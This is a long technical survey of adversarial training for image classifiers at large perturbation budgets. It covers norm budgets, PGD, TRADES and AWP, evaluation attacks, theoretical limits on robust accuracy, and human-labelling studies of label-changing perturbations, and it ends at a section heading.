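# Training deep classifiers to resist large adversarial perturbations

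## Perturbation budgets, adversarial training and what counts as large

An image classifier takes an image and scores each class on a fixed list, such as "frog" or "deer". It predicts the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn their numerical weights from labelled images. They do very well on ordinary pictures, but anyone with access to the weights of an ordinarily trained network can usually flip its prediction to an unrelated class by changing the image too faintly for a person to notice. The change is called a perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example.

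Adversarial training, the main defence, trains the network on perturbed images with their original labels so that it learns to keep its answer when an image changes slightly. Most research on it deals with perturbations too small to matter to a person. This report covers a smaller body of work that tries to extend the method to perturbations people can see, some of which begin to alter what the picture shows.

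### Measuring the size of a perturbation

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier assigns z to a different class, every pixel value in z lies in the valid range from 0 to 1, and the distance from x to z is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance measure.

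The perturbation δ = z − x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the image, and its size is usually measured by the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list, max |δᵢ|, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every value in the image change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²), so under an ℓ2 budget a large change to one value leaves less for the others.

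Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often give budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the pixel range, 16/255 about 6% and 32/255 about 13%. An ℓ∞ budget lets every value change by that amount at once, so the total change can be large. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If all of them move by 16/255, the ℓ2 distance is √3072 × 16/255, or about 3.48, which is about seven times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the same dataset. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 moves each value by only 2.3/255 if spread evenly, but it can also move a single value by half the range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 would not allow. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so a result in one norm does not translate directly into the other.

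The standard budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs) come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. It adopted thresholds already established in the literature, which earlier researchers had chosen so that the true label should stay the same anywhere within the budget. The budget for MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats 8/255 as the standard budget for SVHN (photographed house numbers), as on CIFAR-10.

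| Dataset | Values per image | Standard ℓ∞ budget | Share of pixel range | ℓ2 distance if every value moves by the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 30% | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 3.1% | 1.74 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 8/255 | 3.1% | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (at 224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 1.6% | 6.09 |

The budget for MNIST is almost ten times the budget for CIFAR-10. MNIST digits are close to pure white on pure black, so a shift of 0.3 still leaves the strokes at 0.7 and the background at 0.3. Budgets are therefore comparable only within one dataset and one norm.

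Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on accuracy against every perturbation within the budget, because a better attack might succeed where the one used failed. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is intractable in general. At a budget of 8/255, a single CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, which is lower than that of ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) found this gap smaller in recent robust models but still substantial.

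### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, and L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. E is the average over images. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most within the budget, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

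Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it. The cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

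The step size is α, and Π pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Follow one colour value that starts at 100. The budget allows anything from 92 to 108. PGD begins at a random point in that interval, say 103. If the gradient is positive, the first two steps take the value to 105 and 107. The third would reach 109, and the projection returns it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, and the whole image gets a new gradient at each step. After the seventh step, the training program computes the loss on the perturbed image with its original label, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. Then it takes the next batch of images and starts again. (On MNIST the settings were 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3.)

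The weight update relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the worst-case perturbation is also a valid direction for improving the outer objective under certain smoothness conditions. Deep networks break those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and relied on experiments instead. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attack using only gradients would not find much worse perturbations than PGD does. The evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 at standard budgets, so the conjecture may not hold at larger ones.

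### TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation

Many later methods start from one of two changes to this recipe. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into ordinary mistakes and correct predictions that sit too close to a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

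The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, which does not use the label, penalises any difference between the prediction on the clean image, f(x), and the prediction on a perturbed copy, f(x′). The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

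Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) addresses a different problem. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 84% robust accuracy on its training images and only 43% on test images. AWP adds a second worst case to the objective, this time over the weights:

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ in each layer l

Here ρ is the adversarial loss, w the weights and v a small shift in them. Each training step perturbs the images, moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update at that shifted point, and then removes the shift. This makes the network's loss less sensitive to changes in its weights, which tends to go with a smaller gap between training and test performance. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the gain comes mainly from suppressing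 overfitting to the training attacks, and that too large a weight perturbation lowers robust accuracy. AWP can be added to other methods, and Addepalli and colleagues build their method for large budgets on one such combination, AWP-TRADES.

### The attacks behind the reported numbers

A weak attack can overestimate robust accuracy, so later papers use a few stronger ones, most commonly AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein. They found two weaknesses in plain PGD, its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant changes no prediction, but it can reduce that gradient to zero in floating-point arithmetic. PGD then stalls even though the network is no more robust.

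AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It begins with steps of twice the budget and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this takes the best rival's score minus the true class's score, and divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores cancels out.
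- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square, which uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For 13 of them, robust accuracy under the attack was more than 10% lower than reported.

GAMA-PGD comes from *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020). It is designed to improve the start of the search, where the steepest direction may lead toward a class whose boundary is not the nearest. The attack maximises the margin between the best wrong class and the true class, plus λ times the squared distance between the network's current output and its output on the clean image. The added term favours classes whose probability has already changed a lot. λ decays to zero, so the attack ends by maximising the margin alone. Sriramanan and colleagues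 recommend a 100-step version for evaluation. At 8/255 its results are close to AutoAttack's: a TRADES network tested by Addepalli and colleagues had 49.6% robust accuracy under GAMA-PGD and 49.4% under AutoAttack.

Square and RayS are black-box attacks, which query the network without seeing its weights. Square, introduced in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), needs the class scores. It starts with vertical stripes of the largest perturbation the budget allows, then recolours square patches at random positions, keeping a change only if it brings the network closer to an error. The patches shrink as the search continues. Square is unaffected by gradient masking (a distorted loss surface that defeats gradient attacks without real robustness) because it never computes a gradient. RayS, introduced in *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020), needs only the predicted label. It considers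 directions in which every value moves up or down by the same amount, flips the signs of whole blocks, and checks whether the new direction reaches a different prediction sooner. If so, a binary search locates the boundary. On some published defences, Chen and Gu found robust accuracy up to 28% lower than PGD had indicated.

At large budgets, the choice of attack also affects what robust accuracy measures. Addepalli and colleagues use gradient attacks at 8/255 but Square and RayS at 16/255, because gradient attacks on a robust network at the larger budget can produce label-changing perturbations, which make the image look like another class to a person too. At 16/255, the TRADES network above kept 19.3% accuracy against GAMA-PGD, a gradient attack, and 27.8% against Square. The gap may come partly from images where the network was right to change its answer and partly from Square being a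 weaker attack, but these two figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

### Two meanings of "large"

Papers call a perturbation large for two reasons that are easily confused. One is that it exceeds the benchmark's standard budget. For example, 16/255 is twice the standard budget on CIFAR-10. The other is that people can see the change but would still give the image the same label.

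On MNIST, the standard budget of 0.3 is already large enough to turn a black background visibly grey. On CIFAR-10, 16/255 is roughly where perturbations are both visible and larger than the standard budget. Addepalli and colleagues describe 8/255 as imperceptible and 16/255 as "moderate", with some perturbed images looking unchanged and others partly altered. They argue that at 32/255 many perturbations change the label a person would give, so robustness at that size has no practical relevance. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) are less restrictive in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, training on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to about 32/255 and on MNIST up to about 0.4.

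A perturbation budget is large if it is well above the standard budget for the same dataset and norm. A perturbation is label-preserving if it doesn't change the label a person would give the input, called the oracle label, whether or not the perturbation is visible. A large budget normally allows many label-preserving perturbations and may also allow some that change the oracle label.

### Why go beyond the standard budget

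Networks trained at the standard perturbation budget are much less robust to larger perturbations. Shaeiri and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained at 0.3 and found 91% robust accuracy at that budget but 15% at 0.4. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 had 53% robust accuracy at that budget, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255.

Addepalli and colleagues argue that this matters because real attackers don't keep to a norm bound. If a visible change fools the classifier and no person checks the image, the attack still succeeds. The argument is sound, but it also counts against the larger norm budgets they propose. An attacker who ignores a limit of 8/255 will ignore 16/255 as well, and can rotate or shift the image, changes that an ℓ∞ budget describes badly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call the choice of perturbation set a "domain specific"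 question. Addepalli and colleagues reply that a distance matched to human perception would be as hard to build as a classifier that matches human judgement, so a larger norm budget is the well-defined option available now. It is therefore a reasonable research target, though it describes actual attackers poorly.

Shaeiri and colleagues give another reason to train with larger budgets, which does not depend on attackers. Networks often rely on "shortcut features", patterns that correlate with the class but have no logical connection to it. A perturbation can hide such a pattern only if the budget is big enough, so training with a larger budget should make the network rely on fewer shortcut features.

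A toy model from Tsipras and colleagues shows how the perturbation budget determines which features remain useful. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each with mean η times the label and noise of standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time. But an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 is enough to reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean, while the strong feature keeps its sign under any budget below 1. In the same model, a feature with a mean of 0.1 times the label would still be somewhat predictive at a budget of 0.06 but would be misleading at 0.12. Raising the budget therefore makes more features unusable, including some that predict well on clean images.

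It is less certain whether real networks gain from this. Shaeiri and colleagues report that networks trained at larger budgets have more interpretable saliency maps (pictures of which pixels drive a prediction), though interpretability is partly a matter of visual judgement. They also took two MNIST networks, trained at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, and tested them with a PGD attack under an ℓ2 budget of 5, a kind of perturbation not used in training. The network trained at 0.4 kept about 60% accuracy, against 30% for the other. The difference is large, but it comes from a single attack on the easiest of the datasets.

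## How large a budget any classifier could resist

A network can fail at a large budget because its training went badly or because no classifier could have succeeded. To tell which, researchers need to know the lowest error that any classifier could reach at that budget, given perfect knowledge of which images occur and with which labels. They can calculate this limit exactly for a few simple models of data. For real images they can calculate it only on a finite sample, and the result supports weaker conclusions than it first appears to.

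### The optimal robust classifier

Shaeiri and colleagues define the adversarial error of a classifier h as the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes it wrong:

R_adv(h) = P( h(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

The optimal robust classifier is the h with the smallest adversarial error, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution of images and labels. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary optimal classifier, which picks the most probable label for each image.

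At larger budgets, the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may not be the most accurate under attack. Shaeiri and colleagues give an example with only two images, which are equally likely, have different labels and are no more than ε apart. The ordinary optimal classifier labels both correctly, but under attack it gets both wrong, because the attacker can turn each image into the other. A classifier that always gives the same one of the two labels is right half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack.

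An attacker with budget ε can move two images to their midpoint if they are at most 2ε apart. The classifier has to give the midpoint a single label, so if the images belong to different classes, it will be wrong about one of them. In any finite set of images, some error is therefore unavoidable once ε reaches half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

This limit applies to every possible classifier, whereas some earlier results covered only particular families. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved limits for linear and quadratic classifiers. In one of their examples, 2 × 2 images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and every pixel is 0.05 brighter in the vertical images and 0.05 darker in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by overall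 brightness, and an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.1 can defeat it. Images from different classes are about 1.43 apart, however, so a more flexible classifier could resist perturbations of up to about 0.71, about seven times the linear classifier's limit.

Shaeiri and colleagues also prove that finding the optimal robust classifier is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof starts from a graph (nodes, some joined by edges) and turns each node into a data point with its own class. An optimal classifier would then reveal the largest set of nodes that are all at least three edges apart, which is known to be hard to find.

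The proof has a gap because it counts only attacks that turn one data point into another. All the points it constructs lie within 2ε of each other, so an attacker who can stop at midpoints makes every pair conflict, and the best classifier is then trivial to find. Halving the budget in the ℓ∞ version repairs the argument. Only joined nodes then conflict, so the best deterministic classifier corresponds to the largest set of nodes with no edges between them, which is also NP-hard to find. This difficulty arises only with more than two classes, and an efficient method for two is described below.

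### Two models with exact answers

In the Gaussian model of Shaeiri and colleagues, two equally common classes each spread evenly in all directions around a centre, with standard deviation σ. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget, and the proof assumes that the classifier's decision boundary is continuous. If the centres are a distance D apart, the lowest possible adversarial error is

Φ( (2ε − D) / 2σ )

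where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker's best move is to push every image straight toward the other class, so the classes behave as if their centres were 2ε closer together. The best boundary lies halfway between the centres at every budget.

Suppose the centres are 4σ apart. With no attack, each centre is 2σ from the boundary and 2.3% of images fall on the wrong side. A budget of σ reduces the effective distance to σ and raises the error to 15.9%. At a budget of 2σ, the attacker can make the two classes coincide, and the error is 50%. It stays there at larger budgets, since always giving the same answer is right half the time. Robustness in this model therefore declines gradually, with the error already about seven times its original value at half the budget that reduces every classifier to chance.

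*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves a more general result that drops the continuity assumption and allows other norms and unequal noise. It gives the same formula for the case above. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best classifier can change as the budget grows, as in the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues.

Shaeiri and colleagues' other model, a multi-dimensional Bernoulli distribution, is closer to MNIST. Every pixel is black or white, and each of two equally common classes has a template. Each pixel in an image independently matches the template of the image's class with probability ½ + t. The best classifier picks the class whose template matches more pixels. If the templates differ at five pixels and each pixel matches 80% of the time, the error is 5.8%.

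Now suppose an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, where black is 0 and white is 1. If ε is below 0.5, no pixel can cross 0.5, so rounding each value to 0 or 1 recovers the original image exactly. The lowest possible error therefore stays at 5.8% for every ε below 0.5, then jumps to 50% at 0.5.

The assumption that pixels are independent affects the 5.8% but not the position of the jump. Rounding would work for any purely black-and-white images, with any number of classes. This helps explain why budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 are possible on MNIST, which is nearly black-and-white. The argument does not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose colour values fill the whole range. It also depends heavily on the norm. If the attacker could instead flip whole pixels, one flip would raise the lowest error in the five-pixel example to 26.3%, and two would reduce every classifier to chance. (This calculation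 assumes, as Shaeiri and colleagues do, that the classifier treats all images with the same number of matching pixels alike.)

No classifier can resist a budget of 0.5 on images with values from 0 to 1. Every value is within 0.5 of the middle, so the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is correct only if the original belonged to that class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%. The attack needs no gradients or knowledge of the network, so a much higher reported accuracy at this budget means that the evaluation used too weak an attack. For colour photographs, 0.5 is a very loose upper bound on the budget a classifier could resist, about four times the 32/255 that Shaeiri and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10.

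### How far apart the classes are in real datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for a tighter limit by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. Two of their four datasets needed cleaning first. An image that appears twice with different labels makes some error unavoidable even at a budget of zero, and SVHN contained one such image, as well as a very noisy example. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet regrouped into nine classes, had three duplicated images labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, plus two noisy ones.

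Halving the distances gives the budgets at which conflicts begin:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Budget at which the first pair conflicts | Average distance to the nearest image of another class | Half that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27/255 | 0.479 | 61/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 12/255 | 0.264 | 34/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 23/255 | 0.492 | 63/255 |

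Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times typical attack budgets. That overstates how much the budget could grow, because the distance should be compared with 2ε and because their MNIST budget of 0.1 is a third of the standard one. The first conflict appears at about 3.4 times the standard budget on CIFAR-10, but at only 1.5 times on SVHN and 1.2 times on MNIST.

At 16/255, no two CIFAR-10 training images conflict, so some classifier could label all 50,000 correctly under any attack within that budget. At least one pair conflicts in each of CIFAR-10 at 32/255, SVHN at 16/255 and MNIST at 0.4, but a single pair forces only one error. The averages in the table are far above the minimums, so conflicts at these budgets probably involve a small share of the images, although the exact number can't be calculated from an average.

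### Counting the errors no classifier can avoid

Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the minimum error directly for two classes. They link every pair of conflicting images, one from each class, and find the largest set of links in which no image appears twice, called a maximum matching. Any classifier must get at least one image wrong in each matched pair. A classical theorem guarantees that some classifier makes no more errors than that, so the bound is exact for the sample. If the maximum matching among 2,000 images of each class had 400 links, the best classifier would make 400 errors on 4,000 images, or 10%.

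The general version, for two equally common classes, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to match one distribution to another. Let C be the smallest possible fraction of pairs that don't conflict when the images of one class are paired with those of the other. The minimum error is then (1 − C)/2. In the example, at least 1,600 of the 2,000 pairs don't conflict, however the images are paired, so C is 0.8 and the minimum error is again 10%.

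Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to the classes numbered 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), using 2,000 training images per class. On MNIST the ℓ∞ bound was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where the grey-image attack makes every pair conflict. This budget is higher than the 0.37 in the table because the sample is smaller and leaves out the other eight digits.

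With ℓ2 budgets, adversarially trained networks had higher error than the minimum possible, even on the images used to calculate that minimum, and the gap grew with the budget. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that too many perturbed images lie close to the boundary at those budgets. But training fails at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, even though the optimal classifier falls to chance at a much larger budget there than on the other two datasets. Conflicts between images cannot explain this difference, which suggests that the training causes much of the difficulty on CIFAR-10.

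Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extend the calculation to any number of classes. They allow a classifier to give probabilities instead of a single label, and solve a linear program:

maximise Σ pᵥqᵥ, with every qᵥ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵥ ≤ 1 over each conflicting set

Here pᵥ is the probability of example v, and qᵥ is the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst perturbation. A conflicting set contains examples of different classes that the attacker can turn into one common image. The probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes for that image add up to 1, so the values of q in the set cannot add up to more than 1. The minimum error is 1 minus the maximum of Σ pᵥqᵥ under these constraints.

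Knowing which pairs of examples conflict is not enough to determine the best possible accuracy under attack. Suppose three equally likely examples come from three different classes, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same image. If the attacker can also turn all three into one image, the best accuracy is a third. If not, a classifier can split its probability evenly between the two possible classes wherever two examples can meet, and so label every example correctly half the time. This second case can arise under an ℓ2 budget. It cannot arise under an ℓ∞ budget, because the perturbations allowed around each image form a box, and boxes that all overlap in pairs always share a common point.

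The example also shows that randomising can help, since a deterministic classifier would get only one of the three examples right in either case. Most trained networks are deterministic. The bound from Dai and colleagues still holds for them, but it may be lower than any of them could reach.

The exact bound can be impractical to calculate. With ten classes of 5,000 images each, there are around 10³⁷ sets to consider. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the size of the sets, which gives a lower bound on the minimum error, and use a separate method for an upper bound. They report that the two bounds are nearly equal at budgets used in practice. Combining the results for all pairs of classes takes less computation but gives a very loose bound. They also find that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of the optimum with many classes than with two, so the two-class comparisons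 of Bhagoji and colleagues probably underestimate how much networks could improve.

### From a separated sample to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues conclude from their measurements that a classifier can in principle be both robust and accurate, and that classifiers fall short because of current training methods. They prove that if every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class makes no errors at budget r. A perturbation of size r leaves an image at most r from its own class and at least r from any other, so the prediction stays the same except possibly when there is a tie.

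The proof is sound, but its premise is about every image the distribution can produce, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect very close images from different classes to be rare enough to have little effect on test accuracy.

To check that neural networks can represent such a classifier, they trained standard networks with access to the test images. Robust accuracy on those images reached 99.99% on CIFAR-10 and 99.90% on SVHN at about 8/255, and 99.98% on MNIST at 0.1. The same kind of CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained in the normal way, had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images and 43.5% on test images. At the standard budget, the main obstacle is therefore generalising to new images. These experiments did not cover large budgets, where networks can fail to learn robustness even on their training images.

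Yang and colleagues also measured the distances after assigning random labels to the images. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still enough to avoid any conflict up to almost 16/255. By the same reasoning, a classifier exists that gives every training image its assigned random label under attack at 8/255. But no method could use those labels to predict random labels on new images with better than 10% accuracy. Separation in a training set is therefore no evidence that a robust classifier can be learned from it.

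The smallest distances between classes are larger with the real labels than with random ones, and Yang and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that real classes are further apart than random groups. But the average distance on CIFAR-10 hardly changes, from 0.479 with the real labels to 0.476 with random ones. Most images have no close neighbours of any class, because 50,000 images are very sparse in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The distances mostly reflect that sparseness and are little evidence of where one class ends and another begins.

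None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.220 of a training image from another class, so with about 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of new images from the same source would conflict with a training image at 16/255. This bound doesn't cover conflicts between new images and the vast number of possible images in neither set. Adding more images can't increase the smallest distance between classes but may reduce it.

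The transport bounds have the same weakness. A classifier fitted to a particular sample can exploit chance patterns in it, so the minimum error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the minimum for the whole distribution. A clearly positive bound is therefore a real warning, but a bound of zero is only weak evidence that robust classification is possible. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead derives bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class's distribution. This avoids the problem of small samples, but applying such bounds to photographs requires knowing or assuming those distributions.

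## When a perturbation changes what the image shows

For the limits in the previous section, a prediction is correct if it matches the original label, whatever the attacker has done to the image. At a large budget, this rule can count mistakes as correct. If an attacker alters a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, a classifier is considered robust if it still predicts "3" and fooled if it predicts "5". How much this matters depends on how often a perturbation within the budget can change the oracle label. Several groups have asked people to label perturbed digits and photographs and found that some labels change even at standard budgets.

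### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define two kinds of error. They assume an oracle O, which gives each image the label a person would give it or marks it as impossible to label. Let f be a classifier and x an image that it classifies correctly, so f(x) = O(x). An image x* no more than ε from x is then

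- a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and people can still label x*.

A sensitivity example is the usual kind of adversarial example. In an invariance example, the perturbation changes the image's true class without changing the classifier's prediction. The limit ε keeps this second attack from being trivial. Without it, an attacker could take any ordinary 3 that the classifier misclassifies as an 8 and present it as an altered 8.

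The definition of a sensitivity example relies on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the oracle label, but it doesn't mention the oracle. If a perturbation does change that label from "3" to "5", a classifier that correctly switches its prediction to "5" still counts as fooled.

Addepalli and colleagues use terms that depend only on the image and the budget, not on any classifier. Their Oracle-Invariant set contains every image within the budget that keeps the oracle label of x, and their Oracle-Sensitive set contains every image that doesn't. These correspond to label-preserving and label-changing perturbations. The two vocabularies are easy to mix up, because sensitivity examples come from the Oracle-Invariant set and invariance examples from the Oracle-Sensitive set:

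| Perturbation | Classifier keeps its prediction | Classifier changes its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving (Oracle-Invariant) | Correct | Sensitivity example |
| Label-changing (Oracle-Sensitive) | Invariance example | Correct if it predicts the new label |

Addepalli and colleagues do not require any particular prediction for images that people cannot label. Under robust accuracy, every changed prediction counts as an error and every unchanged one as a success, so the measure is fair only if perturbations within the budget rarely or never change the correct label.

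### Why one radius cannot prevent both errors

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε solves this problem as long as the distance measure disagrees with human judgement. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same oracle label than to any image with a different one. The usual norms are not aligned. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 perturbation of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, gives a similar example. A perturbation of 23.2 removes a tennis ball from a photograph, while a perturbation of 24.3 to the same photograph is nearly invisible.

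Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different oracle label. If the distance is misaligned around x, some image x₁ has the same label as x but lies further away than ε*(x). Now suppose a classifier is robust at x within a budget ε:

- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the budget doesn't reach x₁. The classifier may get x₁ wrong, even if x₁ looks just like x.
- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the budget includes an image x₂ that people label differently. The classifier keeps the original label on x₂, which makes x₂ an invariance example.

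The error at x₂ is unavoidable for any classifier that meets the robustness goal when the budget is too large, but the error at x₁ is only possible when the budget is too small, since a classifier may generalise beyond the budget it was built for. Alignment is also a very strict condition. It requires any two photographs of frogs to be closer to each other than either is to any photograph of something else, so x₁ could be a photograph of another frog. The argument matters in practice when x₁ is a slightly altered copy of x, as with the noisy goldfinch.

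Using one budget for a whole dataset is also difficult because ε*(x) varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and concluded that a consistent radius may be hard to set. Choosing a separate radius for each image would solve that problem, but the norm would still be misaligned around each image.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfectly aligned distance measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, you could classify every image correctly by storing one example of each class and giving any new image the label of the nearest example, because the definition of alignment guarantees that the nearest example has the right label. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, you could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives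 them the same label and to 1 if it doesn't. The result covers only perfect distances, so an imperfect one that ranks images roughly as people do could still be a large improvement on ℓ∞.

### Asking people to label altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often perturbations change labels on MNIST, which they describe as the only dataset with strongly robust models at the time. Their automated method takes a test digit and searches for a similar training image of another class, after trying rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and size changes of up to 50%. For the ℓ∞ attack, they chose target classes that gave convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1. The method then moves each pixel toward the matching image by at most ε. It doesn't use a classifier, so the same altered digits can be used to test any model.

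The team made 100 examples this way at each budget. One team member also edited 50 random test digits by hand, trying to turn each into a different digit with an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the modified digit agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling can't explain the new labels.

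At ε = 0.3, the standard budget, the automated method changed the label of 21% of the digits and the manual edits changed 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Much of the increase is probably due to the reduced contrast between old and new strokes. At 0.3, old strokes keep a pixel value of at least 0.7 and new ones reach at most 0.3, but at 0.4 the values can be as close as 0.6 and 0.4.

The 21% may be too high for the stated threshold. Jacobsen and colleagues give the same figure in their table, but they write that at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 14 digits and on the old label for 74, which leaves 12 without a consensus. The 21% probably includes digits where the new label was only the most common answer. There is a similar discrepancy in the results for an attack that limits how many pixels change instead of how much each pixel changes. Tramèr and colleagues report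 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 digits. The earlier version reports 48 changed labels, and its counts add up to 100.

### A correct proof about the wrong label

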